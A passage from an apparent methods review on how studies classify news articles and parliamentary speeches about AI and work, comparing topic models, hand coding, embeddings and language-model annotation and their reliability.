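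Ndulue found it interesting that such a rare narrative dominated the most influential stories, as measured by links from other media. Most of the ten most-linked items concern automation and jobs, but not all are frightening. One is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2020 AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. Two others, about the treatment of workers, cover an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women and Amazon's patents for wristbands that track warehouse staff. Six of the ten came out before 2018, and several were reports by consultancies or research institutes.

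Media Cloud also looked for groups of sources that used similar words, without defining the groups in advance. The algorithm found four, which Ndulue identified as economic research, business logistics, mainstream media, and the technology industry with its trade press. The sources divided by profession and subject, not into optimists and pessimists. Keyword lists also have to suit the medium. Keyword search later failed in a comparison of commentators on X.

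### How a topic model sorts articles

A topic model does not need a list of phrases. The most widely used kind is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) emphasises that LDA works without labelled articles or information about their subjects.

LDA starts from an imaginary account of how people write. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, so "job" is likely in one topic and "patient" in another. Every document has its own mix of topics, for example 30 percent work and 70 percent health. To produce each word, the imaginary writer draws a topic at random from the mix, then draws a word at random from that topic. The probability of word w in document d is therefore

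P(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) × φ(k,w)

where θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in the document and φ(k,w) is the probability of the word in that topic. If "job" has a probability of 0.05 in the work topic and 0.001 in the health topic, it should make up 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0157 of the words in this document, or about 1.6 percent.

The topic model LDA treats each document as if it were generated by drawing words from a mix of topics. With one topic about food and another about cute animals, this process might produce "broccoli panda adorable cherries eating", an example from *A Correspondence Analysis Framework for Author-Conference Recommendations* (2020). People don't write this way, but a computer can run the process in reverse. As *The Shifting Attention of Political Leaders* (2022) explains, LDA uses the words in real documents to estimate the topics and mixes most likely to have generated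 them. Researchers choose the number of topics, then name each one after looking at its most typical words.

Word order plays no part in any of this, and for that reason LDA is a "bag-of-words" method. Hopeful and fearful articles can easily end up in the same topic as a result. Take four invented headlines:

| Headline | Words that LDA counts |
|---|---|
| Economists: AI will create more jobs than it destroys | economist, create, job, destroy |
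| Economists: AI will destroy more jobs than it creates | economist, destroy, job, create |
| AI scans help doctors and patients | scan, help, doctor, patient |
| AI scans harm doctors and patients | scan, harm, doctor, patient |

Before fitting the model, researchers usually delete common words such as "will" and "than", along with words that appear in nearly every document, here "AI". In this example they also reduce words to their basic forms. The first two headlines then contain the same words, so no setting of the model can separate them.

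The two hospital headlines differ by one word, but LDA would put them together. Suppose there are two topics and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each headline belongs entirely to one of them. If the topics are jobs and hospitals, each of the four words in the jobs topic has a probability of 1/4. In the hospital topic, "scan", "doctor" and "patient" have a probability of 1/4 each, and "help" and "harm" have 1/8 each. The probability of all 16 words is then (1/4)¹⁴ × (1/8)² = 2⁻³⁴. If the topics are hope and fear instead, each contains eight different words with a probability of 1/8, and the probability of all 16 words is (1/8)¹⁶ = 2⁻⁴⁸. The headlines are therefore about 16,000 times as likely when sorted by subject as when sorted by hope and fear.

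Real articles are longer, and with enough topics LDA may separate some hopeful articles from fearful ones because their vocabularies differ, but it has no particular tendency to do so. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, warn that an ordinary topic model may group euphoric reports of a cure for cancer with alarming reports of rising cancer rates.

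### Ten frames in two newspapers

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, combined LDA with close reading to study articles about AI and automation in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. Removing very short texts and duplicates left 10,089 articles. To choose the number of topics, they compared models with 10 to 220 topics by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words in a text. They chose ten, the smallest number they tried.

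They named one topic "Work". Its most representative words were "economy", "job", "work", "invest", "start-up", "sell", "leader", "robot", "labor" and "employment". This was the most prominent topic over the whole period and peaked in 2016 with 383 articles. These results show that the newspapers often discussed AI together with employment, but not what they said about it, because an article about a coming boom and one about coming mass layoffs could both contain all ten words.

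To find the frames, people had to read. Cools and colleagues took every tenth article, 1,039 in all, and marked 1,937 passages for causes, consequences, solutions, moral judgments, metaphors and catchphrases. They then compared the passages and worked out which devices belonged together, much as Van Gorp had recommended in 2007. The result was ten frames:

- **Positive:** "Gate to heaven", "Helping hand", "Public accountability", "Social progress and economic development"
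- **Neutral:** "Uncertainty", "Ethics"
- **Negative:** "Shortcoming", "Conflict", "Kasparov syndrome" (machines may come to outclass people), "Frankenstein's monster" (people have already lost control)

Of the two extreme frames, "Gate to heaven" was most common in the "Work" and "Science" topics, and "Frankenstein's monster" was also prominent in "Work". "Shortcoming", which presents AI as flawed and in need of human help, appeared 51 times in "Work", and "Conflict" appeared 46 times. The same prediction can support opposite frames. Cools and colleagues illustrate "Gate to heaven" with a future in which people no longer need to work, and "Frankenstein's monster" with machines that take over jobs.

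Cools and colleagues drew these ten frames from the articles, but they supplied the scale from utopia to dystopia on which they placed them. On that scale, coverage leaned towards dystopia until the end of the 1990s and towards utopia afterwards. This trend is for coverage of AI in general, not of AI and work. The "helping hand" frame, for example, was most closely associated with articles about sport. Cools and colleagues do not report intercoder agreement, so it is unclear whether another team would have drawn the same ten frames from the same articles.

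### Seven narratives and the people who tell them

Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers, in *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, collected 485 articles about work from the Belgian press between 2015 and 2021. They identified seven narratives by moving back and forth between the articles and earlier research. For each narrative, they coded whether an article presented it as good or bad for society, whether the outlook was positive or negative, and who was speaking. They also surveyed 570 people about how strongly they believed each narrative, on a scale from 1 ("No, I can't see this happening") to 5 ("Yes, and much faster than we believe now").

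| Narrative | Articles (of 485) | Presented as bad | Positive outlook | Most frequent narrators | Mean belief in survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataism: algorithms and data run society | 276 | 71% | 46% | Technology experts | 2.98 |
| Exterminism: the rich hoard resources while the planet burns | 235 | 97% | 33% | Authors and journalists | 3.63 |
| Re/Upskilling: workers keep learning new skills | 220 | 13% | 61% | Economists and labour-market experts | 4.16 |
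| Augmentation: people and computers enhance one another | 175 | 1% | 69% | Technology experts | 4.04 |
| Singularity: AI surpasses human intelligence | 171 | 59% | 59% | Technology experts | 1.99 |
| Job Destruction: automation causes mass unemployment | 107 | 96% | 57% | Economists and labour-market experts | 2.77 |
| Work Deintensification: people need to work less | 61 | 4% | 33% | Economists and labour-market experts | 2.64 |

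Almost every article contained more than one narrative. The narrative counts add up to 1,245, or about 2.6 per article, so assigning only one narrative to each article would have omitted more than half of what the researchers recorded.

A single label for tone would misrepresent the articles in the Job Destruction row. Of the 107 articles, 103 presented mass unemployment as bad, but 61 had a positive outlook. Many speakers raised the prediction of mass unemployment to reject it. A Belgian employment official, for instance, said the studies behind it had confused tasks with jobs. A keyword search would probably have counted such an article as a warning of job loss.

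Economists generally answered fears of job loss with the Re/Upskilling narrative, and technology experts with the Augmentation narrative. Authors and journalists tended to believe in Job Destruction and to treat it as a step towards Exterminism. Policy makers were the main narrators in only 41 articles, and all other groups, including trade unionists and factory workers, in 31.

Dries and colleagues concluded that belief in Job Destruction divided the speakers best, which gives some support to a division into two packages. But the speakers grouped differently on remedies. Technology experts and authors disagreed about whether mass unemployment was coming, yet most supporters of a universal basic income came from these two groups. Several economists called the idea nonsense.

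The survey tests more directly whether the two packages are opposite ends of one scale. If they were, belief in Re/Upskilling would have a strong negative correlation with belief in Job Destruction. The correlation was −0.03, practically zero, and the one between Augmentation and Job Destruction was a weak −0.21. Belief in Re/Upskilling correlated with belief in Augmentation (0.45), and belief in Job Destruction with belief in Exterminism (0.30). The hopeful beliefs form a loose cluster and so do some of the fearful ones, but people who hold one set are only slightly less likely to hold the other. The researchers chose respondents from particular professions and measured beliefs with short scales, which can make correlations look weaker than they are. Even so, these figures are better evidence of how opinions relate to each other than any count of articles, because respondents could accept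 or reject both packages.

The professions differed less than their public statements suggest. Technology experts averaged 2.44 on Job Destruction and authors and journalists averaged 2.96, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Every group gave its highest ratings to Re/Upskilling and Augmentation. Technology experts were also the most optimistic by temperament, and authors and journalists the least. It is unclear from the survey whether temperament shapes the forecasts, the profession shapes both, or people with certain temperaments choose certain professions.

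Only nine of the 485 articles described the changes as already happening, and 266 placed them in the distant future. This fits Alex Ash's complaint that debates about AI and work neglect present conditions, although articles on "the future of work" will naturally focus on the future.

### Tone in three American dailies

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied articles about AI in general and found that 90 percent focused on the present. Their sample was the 208 articles with AI as a central topic that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded the articles with a 40-variable codebook, and intercoder agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) generally exceeded 0.80.

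The main categories were benefits and costs, which the researchers supplied. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent, but the balance depended heavily on the newspaper and on who was quoted:

| | Articles | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 15% | 58% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 18% | 38% |
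| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Cites only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Cites invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Cites only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

Benefits lead overall because of *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half the articles. In the other two newspapers combined, costs dominated in 46 percent of articles and benefits in 34 percent. A claim that "the elite press" was optimistic about AI in 2021 and 2022 therefore depends on the mix of newspapers. The sample is also entirely American, and studies that use language models as coders report that the negativity of AI news differs by region.

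"Invested" here includes company staff and university researchers who describe their own systems. The pattern does not prove that invested sources make journalists more positive. A reporter covering a product launch will interview the product's developers, and one investigating a harmful product will look for critics. In about a fifth of the articles that cited only invested people, drawbacks still dominated, and Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists had added their own criticism.

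Work played a small part in the coverage. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job loss, although almost 30 percent mentioned economic benefits. The most common complaint, made in more than half of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Some articles presented this as good news for workers, because jobs were safer if AI was progressing more slowly than people had expected. A coder who recorded only the attitude to the technology would mark such an article as negative.

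The cost and benefit categories in this study do not measure the two packages, because a story about biased facial recognition counts as a cost, and one about faster diagnosis as a benefit, even if it never mentions employment. The figure of five articles comes from a year when coverage of AI had dipped, so it would be a poor estimate for 2025 or 2026.

### The same debate coded by hand and by machine

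Zai and colleagues wanted to know whether hand coding and automated coding lead to the same conclusions. They collected 2,594 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The collection covers 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, ending two weeks before ChatGPT was released.

They gave eleven trained coders six frames from earlier research on news about technology. Three of the frames ("boon and bane", "progress" and "economic consequences") could be either pro or contra. The coders recorded every frame they found and who was speaking, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 for frames. They found at least one frame in 1,588 articles.

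For the automated version, the researchers used an extension of topic modelling that estimates sentiment together with topics, because LDA does not measure tone. They generated 100 topics, and two of the researchers assigned each topic to a frame and position after looking at its 15 most representative words. They used separate software to identify the names of people and organisations.

| | Hand coding | Automated coding |
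|---|---|---|
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty frame | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| Prevailing position in the progress and economic frames | Pro | Contra |
| Journalists as a share of speakers | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Politicians as a share of speakers | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The two methods gave similar results for the articles' topics but opposite results for their stance. The automated analysis indicated that the press was worried about AI's economic effects, while the hand coding indicated that it was hopeful. Zai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's use of word combinations without their context.

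The two researchers who labelled the topics agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83, but they were judging lists of 15 words rather than the articles themselves, and their agreement did not prevent the reversal. The hand coding is also imperfect, and the two sets of percentages measure slightly different things, since the coders counted frames and the model estimated how prevalent each one was. But when the two methods disagree about whether an article is for or against something, people who have read the article are the better guide.

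The results for speakers also cast doubt on the lists of names in the CSET and Media Cloud studies, which both counted mentions and found that politicians and technology executives dominated. Journalists do much of the framing but rarely name themselves in their articles, while politicians are easy to detect by name and title. As a result, politicians appeared ten times as prominent in the software's results as in the coders' results.

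Even the hand-coded economic frame is only loosely related to the two packages. Its pro position combines economic growth with more efficient business, and its contra position combines job loss with the fear of falling behind other countries. A minister who warns that Germany is losing the AI race to China would be in the same category as a union leader who warns of layoffs.

### Smaller building blocks

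Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used no ready-made frames. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter (now X) from January 2018 to April 2023. From each article, they used only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", an average of 84 words.

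The researchers used word embeddings instead of LDA. Embeddings represent each word as a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The researchers then looked for a limited set of "discourse atoms", vectors that can be added together in different amounts to approximate any word's vector. The words closest to an atom show what it is about. According to Anthis and colleagues, LDA topics usually stop making sense once there are more than 10 or 20, while this method can produce 100 or 200.

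Several of the atoms they list concern work:

| Label | Source | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Job Replacement | News | beings, machines, replace, work alongside, displacing |
| Job Replacement | Twitter | displace, displaced, lose their, wages, being replaced |
| Reskilling | News | lifelong learning, soft skills, skills, critical thinking, emotional intelligence |
| Automating Manual Labor | News | time-consuming, repetitive, tedious, manual, mundane |
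| Efficiency | Twitter | efficiency, performance, operational efficiency, productivity, efficiencies |
| Labor Costs | News | costs, labour costs, labor costs, productivity, rates |
| Hollywood Strike | News | residuals, unions, SAG-AFTRA, writers and actors, strike |

Neither the optimistic package nor the precarity package appears here as a unit. Efficiency, Reskilling and the automation of tedious work could all be parts of the optimistic package, and the Twitter version of Job Replacement could be part of the precarity package. Labor Costs could belong to either, since what employers spend on labor is workers' wages.

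The number of atoms is large partly because the researchers set the model to produce a hundred. They also wrote the labels themselves. Embeddings do not fully solve the problem of tone. In the news version of Job Replacement, the nearest words include both "work alongside" and "displacing", presumably because the two verbs appear in similar contexts, such as "robots will work alongside nurses" and "robots will displace nurses".

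Anthis and colleagues call the atoms "atomic frames" and treat them as parts that people combine into larger frames. An entrepreneur might combine the atom for computer chips with the one for the fourth industrial revolution, while a critic might combine computer chips with fear. The researchers also interviewed 57 AI professionals. From the texts and interviews, they identified three main debates, none of which is the dispute between optimism and precarity at work: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

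This is the strongest evidence among the newspaper studies that there are natural ways to sort public talk about AI other than into two groups. It is weaker evidence against the packages themselves, which may be habitual combinations of smaller elements. Researchers could test this by grouping articles with similar combinations of elements, as Matthes and Kohring proposed.

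## Studies in which a language model codes the frame

Zai and colleagues' topic model got the press's stance wrong, but their hand coding took eleven people. Researchers increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for this coding. A language model uses word order and context, so it can distinguish "AI will create more jobs than it destroys" from the opposite claim. It also works in many languages and costs much less than a team of coders, though researchers still have to define the frames.

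### From codebook to prompt

Researchers write a codebook, as they would for human coders, and turn it into a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each text. They usually ask for the answer in fixed fields so that software can count the labels. They also tend to set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that repeated runs give nearly the same labels.

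Suppose a member of parliament says, "AI will make our factories more competitive, but it will cost clerks their jobs, and we owe them retraining." With the fields that Chueri and Törnberg used in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), the answer might be:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Relevance to AI and work | Direct |
| Primary diagnosis | Opportunity |
| Secondary diagnosis | Threat |
| Primary response | Training |
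| Secondary response | None |
| Evidence | "it will cost clerks their jobs" |

The evidence field lets a person check the label without rereading the whole speech. A second coder might well reverse the order of the two diagnoses here.

Chueri and Törnberg did not tell the model the speaker's party family, whether the party was in government, or which hypotheses they were testing. A model told that a speaker was on the far left might apply the threat label to the speech because far-left politicians usually talk that way, and the study would then report a party difference that came from the model rather than the speeches. Blinding a model to the speaker is never complete, though, because politicians say "our government" or "we Greens", and a famous speech may be in the model's training data.

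The last step is to compare the model's labels with human labels for a sample of the texts.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Germany, the United States, Chile, Kenya and Taiwan. They included only lower houses and single chambers, so the sample leaves out senators such as Bernie Sanders.

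Few of these speeches concern AI and work, and Chueri and Törnberg looked for them in two stages. They first used dictionaries of terms for AI, automation and algorithms in each language to select 19,411 candidates. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified 5,317 of these, or 27 percent, as about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg made the dictionaries broad because the model could discard irrelevant speeches but could not recover any that the dictionaries had missed.

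Of the 5,317 speeches, 3,076 linked AI directly to matters such as jobs, wages or control at work. The rest connected AI to work more broadly, for example through productivity or the capacity of public services. Including these speeches may tilt the sample towards optimism, since a speech that praises productivity can qualify without mentioning workers.

The human check had two parts. The lead coder labelled 538 speeches, and a second coder labelled 190 that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, with many borderline cases and rare responses:

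| Agreement between model and human coder | 538 speeches | 190 difficult speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, accuracy | 97.8% | 85.8% |
| Relevance, Cohen's kappa | 0.947 | 0.679 |
| Diagnosis, micro-F1 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Response, micro-F1 | 0.878 | 0.828 |

These scores are high, but micro-F1 is little affected by errors on rare frames because, unlike macro-F1, it pools the decisions for all frames before calculating a single score. Suppose the human coder assigned 1,000 response labels, 23 of them for compensation, and the model reproduced all the others but missed those 23. Its micro-F1 would be 0.99, while its macro-F1 over four responses would be 0.75. The lower response score in the difficult sample, which contained more of the rare categories, suggests that those categories are harder to code.

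Speeches about AI and work remained rare in parliament but grew quickly, from about 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6 percent in early 2026. Over that period, the share of speeches matched by the AI dictionaries rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of these about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent.

Party families differed much less in how often they discussed AI and work than in what they said about it. The percentages below are shares of the speeches that contained a clear diagnosis:

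| Party family | Threat | Opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Less than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More common than opportunity | Less common than threat | Regulation and enablement about equal |
| Social democratic | About as common as opportunity | About as common as threat | Enablement and investment |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

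The position of the radical right is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for such parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and competition than about workplace regulation.

Judged by the primary diagnosis alone, Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the countries that leaned most towards threat, while the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards opportunity.

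After allowing for party family, country and year, parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to support enablement. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. Governing may make politicians more optimistic, because ministers have to defend a national strategy, but the comparison does not show that taking office changed anyone's view.

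### Do diagnosis and response form packages?

Chueri and Törnberg took the categories of threat and opportunity from earlier theory, not from the speeches. But they coded diagnosis and response separately, so they could see which went together. Speeches that diagnosed a threat leaned strongly towards regulation, while speeches that diagnosed an opportunity overwhelmingly favoured enablement. Social democrats were in the middle because they gave both kinds of speech, each with its usual response. This is fairly good evidence that the speeches combine diagnosis and response in two packages, threat with regulation and opportunity with enablement.

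The model's coding may have made the link between diagnosis and response look stronger than it is. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that language models appear to choose labels one at a time rather than jointly. A model that has just written "threat" may be more likely to label a vague proposal as regulation. Researchers could test this by coding diagnosis and response in separate runs.

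The remedies in the speeches also differ from those in the public debate. Chueri and Törnberg defined compensation broadly, to include income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income. It made up only 2.3 percent of all responses in the speeches, although political economists had expected it to be central. Enablement and investment accounted for 55.2 percent, and regulation and restriction for 21.8 percent. A robot tax counted as regulation rather than compensation if its purpose was to slow the replacement of workers.

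Training, at 20.6 percent, was about equally common in every party family, so a call for training does not show which policy package a speaker supports. In 2025 a speaker from Britain's Labour Party accepted that AI displaces workers and stressed skills and free AI training. A speaker from Canada's New Democratic Party made a similar diagnosis but wanted employment insurance and income support.

### Speeches with both diagnoses

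In the four families on the right, the shares for opportunity and threat add up to more than 100 percent because one speech can contain both. Every speech in this calculation has at least one diagnosis, so

share with both = share with opportunity + share with threat − 100%

If 80 percent of speeches mention an opportunity and 33 percent mention a threat, 13 percent mention both. If 86 percent mention an opportunity, the overlap rises to 19 percent. These figures are approximate because Chueri and Törnberg estimated the opportunity and threat shares separately.

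Giving each speech only one label would hide the overlap between the opportunity and threat frames. If coders labeled every speech containing both as opportunity, the measured share of right-wing politicians' speeches that mention threats to workers would fall from about 33 percent to between 14 and 20 percent.

However, two labels do not show how a speaker weighs the two diagnoses. Some politicians may mention the threat of job loss only to reject it, as many speakers in the Belgian press did, and others may mention it briefly before arguing at length for investment.

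A single scale also loses information by giving different views the same score. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a language model rated users' views of AI's effect on work in 17,004 conversations, from 1 (highly pessimistic) to 5 (highly optimistic). The middle of the scale covers both people who see opportunities and threats and people who are uncertain. A union official who expects higher productivity and worse working conditions would get the same score as someone with no opinion.

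Researchers sometimes have practical reasons to require a single label. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes a project that classified sentences by the values they express. Its procurement process required one label per sentence, although many sentences expressed several values. When two labels repeatedly seemed to fit the same sentences, the problem could be the definitions or the rule that coders must choose one label.

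A text that contains two frames also differs from a text whose frame is unclear. The parliamentary study uses secondary fields to record texts with two frames. When the frame is unclear, researchers can ask coders to mark every label that would be reasonable. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), this captures more information than a forced choice when the instructions allow more than one answer. The ironic post about a chatbot that "does my job now" needs this method because it can be read two ways, but its author means only one of them.

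### What the threats and opportunities were about

Gemini also wrote a short English summary of what each speech said about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg used software to group similar summaries within each frame, then named the groups after reading examples:

| Frame | Largest groups |
|---|---|
| Threat | Job displacement and income insecurity (53.1%), workplace control (19.5%), falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%), skills gaps (12.5%) |
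| Opportunity | Competitiveness and innovation (37.8%); productivity, new jobs and relief of labour shortages (34.9%) |
| Regulation and restriction | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%); safeguards against displacement (27.2%); regulation compatible with innovation (23.7%); algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight (13.0%) |
| Enablement and investment | Growth and national investment (39.1%); adoption, productivity and public-sector capacity (31.3%); infrastructure and industrial strategy (17.2%); small and medium-sized businesses (12.4%) |
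| Training | Reskilling employees (45.6%), AI talent and research (28.9%), schools and future skills (25.5%) |
| Compensation | Income support (64.0%), shorter working hours (36.0%) |

The threat row gives some support to Alex Ash's complaint that job quality is neglected. The largest group, which combines job displacement with income insecurity, is more than twice as common as workplace control, and few proposals for regulation concern algorithmic management. But income insecurity is also a form of precarity.

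"Falling behind in the AI economy" fits poorly in the precarity package, because people who fear that their country is falling behind usually want faster adoption, as optimists do. The category for economic harm in Zai and colleagues' hand-coded newspaper study had the same problem. Some of the right-wing speeches that mention both opportunity and threat may therefore contain only the optimistic package, since the threat they describe is missing the opportunity AI offers.

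This part of the study is exploratory, and its percentages are less certain than the frame labels. The software put each summary into one group per frame, so a speech about layoffs and surveillance counted under only one of the two. People checked the broad frames but not these groups. Compensation appeared only 125 times, too few for its split to mean much.

### Caution in news from four regions

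In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) prompted language models for the moral of each news story. They collected 48,201 English-language articles from twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and kept 8,924 that were mainly about AI. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024 and concern AI in general, not only AI and work.

Piper and Pearman had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each state the moral of every article in one sentence and reduce that moral to a few keywords. They treated 13 keywords, including "risk", "privacy" and "trust", as signs of caution and 10, including "progress", "efficiency" and "growth", as signs of innovation, and an article could have both.

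Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles than in those from other regions. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points. Piper and Pearman conclude that the difference mostly reflects a negative style of news reporting in North America rather than special concern about AI. To support this, they analysed another 4,000 articles from the search that were not mainly about AI. They estimate that 40.8 percent of the North American articles in this group were negative, compared with 14.9 to 24.5 percent in the other regions.

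The prompts make this conclusion doubtful. Both versions of the sentiment question asked how the article portrayed AI, not how negative its wording was. An article that portrays AI badly will often have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for sentiment removes part of the difference it is supposed to explain. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 points shows that caution usually accompanies a negative portrayal of AI, but North American journalists may still be more worried about AI than journalists elsewhere. It is also unclear what the models rated in articles that barely mentioned AI.

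The choice of model affected the label about as much as the region did. With the first of eight prompts, the estimated chance of a cautionary keyword was 65 percent for a North American article coded by Gemini, 48 percent for a North American article coded by GPT-4o, and 46 percent for a Chinese article coded by Gemini. The regional comparison is still fair, because both models coded every article and the gap remained when Piper and Pearman analysed each model separately. But the estimated share of North American articles that are cautionary depends on which model coded them.

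*The Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied, supplied 39 percent of the North American articles about AI. When Piper and Pearman left out one newspaper at a time, the adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so no single newspaper explains the gap.

Their human check was weaker than the one in the parliamentary study. Pairs of people rated keywords for 100 articles and found 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. The raters judged keywords that the models had already chosen, and someone who accepts "risk" as relevant to an article might not have chosen it over "progress".

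### A labour frame with two sides

In *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) designed a scheme closer to the two packages. They collected 3,770 articles on generative AI and the creative industries from general newspapers, film magazines, and business and technology publications. The articles date from the release of ChatGPT to October 2023, around the end of the Hollywood strikes.

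After reading and discussing the articles, the researchers settled on five frames, one of which was labour. They divided each frame into a positive and a negative half, which for labour are "cost-savings and efficiency" and "job losses and lower wages" respectively. The labour frame therefore came from the texts, but the division into two seems to be the researchers' own, since all five frames have it.

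The two halves of the labour frame can describe the same event. If a studio replaces ten illustrators with software, the studio saves the pay that the illustrators lose. A coder would have to decide whose point of view the article takes, and an article that gives both would need both labels. The positive half also leaves out other optimistic promises, such as new occupations and less tedious work.

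Kessler and colleagues planned to have four people code a sample of the articles and to have the language model DeepSeek apply the same scheme. Their January 2026 paper presents this plan and a working hypothesis but no frame counts, because coding was still under way.

### High agreement and wrong conclusions

Language models do not always match trained coders. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a new set of hand-coded articles from 3,314 American news reports on the 2022 mpox epidemic, because a language model may have seen published data sets during training. People consistently outperformed the generative models, and smaller language models sometimes outperformed them too. The newer models in the parliamentary study may code better, but the paper's main recommendation, to check each task against human labels, applies to any model.

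A language model can label most speeches correctly and still produce a false difference between groups if its errors are unevenly distributed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 government speeches and 400 of 1,000 opposition speeches describe AI as a threat. The model misses 40 of the 400 government speeches and wrongly adds 40 opposition speeches. Across both groups, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. Yet it labels 36 percent of government speeches and 44 percent of opposition speeches as describing AI as a threat, a statistically significant difference caused entirely by its errors.

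In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such mistakes occur. They used 18 language models, including GPT-4o, to repeat 37 coding tasks from earlier social science studies, with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each model's labels.

When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one in 26.3 percent of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 31.7 percent of cases and reversed it in 4.3 percent. Baumann and colleagues combine these rates into one measure of risk:

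(0.263 + 0.317 + 0.043) / 2 = 0.31

Dividing by two averages the results for hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels would give a risk of 0.53. For some models, the risk exceeded 0.65 on a few tasks, including one on frames. On another task, the risk was 0.50 even though F1 was 0.93.

Researchers can also easily manipulate results on purpose. By trying different models and prompts, a researcher could find a difference in 94.4 percent of the cases where none existed, and in 69.7 percent using only the seven best models. A second paper, by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues, also found that researchers have considerable freedom to produce the result they want, according to the blog post *Language Model Hacking*.

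Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are more optimistic about annotation by language models. They took tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts for each. The three researchers independently labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

In the seven tasks where people agreed best, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, excluding the oldest model. In the other seven tasks, alpha was only 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. People agreed most about negative campaigning (0.87) and least about emotive rhetoric, where their agreement was no better than chance. Human coders also disagree about many short social media posts.

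The models tended to disagree with the researchers about the same texts that the researchers disagreed about among themselves. In the better tasks, when two of the researchers agreed on a label, the models matched the third about 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the two disagreed. A more precise codebook for a task about foreign adversaries' domestic politics raised agreement among the researchers from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

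Nakamura and colleagues argue that ambiguous texts and vague rules cause much of the disagreement, so a researcher should not assume that the human label is right. However, the human coders set a low standard, because they had no special training in most of the subjects and, unlike a normal coding team, did not discuss difficult cases. The results show that recent models can match careful people who have only a written codebook, but not that they can match a trained team.

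### When to trust the labels

Baumann's and Nakamura's findings are compatible, partly because the two teams measured different things. Nakamura's team mainly compared labels on individual texts, while Baumann's compared the conclusions researchers would draw from thousands of labels. Several of Nakamura's models are also much newer. Ambiguity may explain some of the errors Baumann's team found but probably not most, because the team removed texts on which human coders had disagreed. However, many of the data sets had only one coder per text and could not be filtered this way. Baumann's team compared the models with random labels, so it is unclear how often a second human team would have changed the conclusions.

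Nakamura and colleagues recommend having several models label the same texts and letting people review those on which the models disagree. This is efficient, but it won't catch mistakes that the models share. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelled Bengali social media posts, and all of them relied heavily on safe default answers. They labelled 65.3 percent of posts neutral and 96.4 percent free of sarcasm. If all the models miss the irony in a remark about losing a job, they agree on the label and nobody reviews it. People should therefore also check a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

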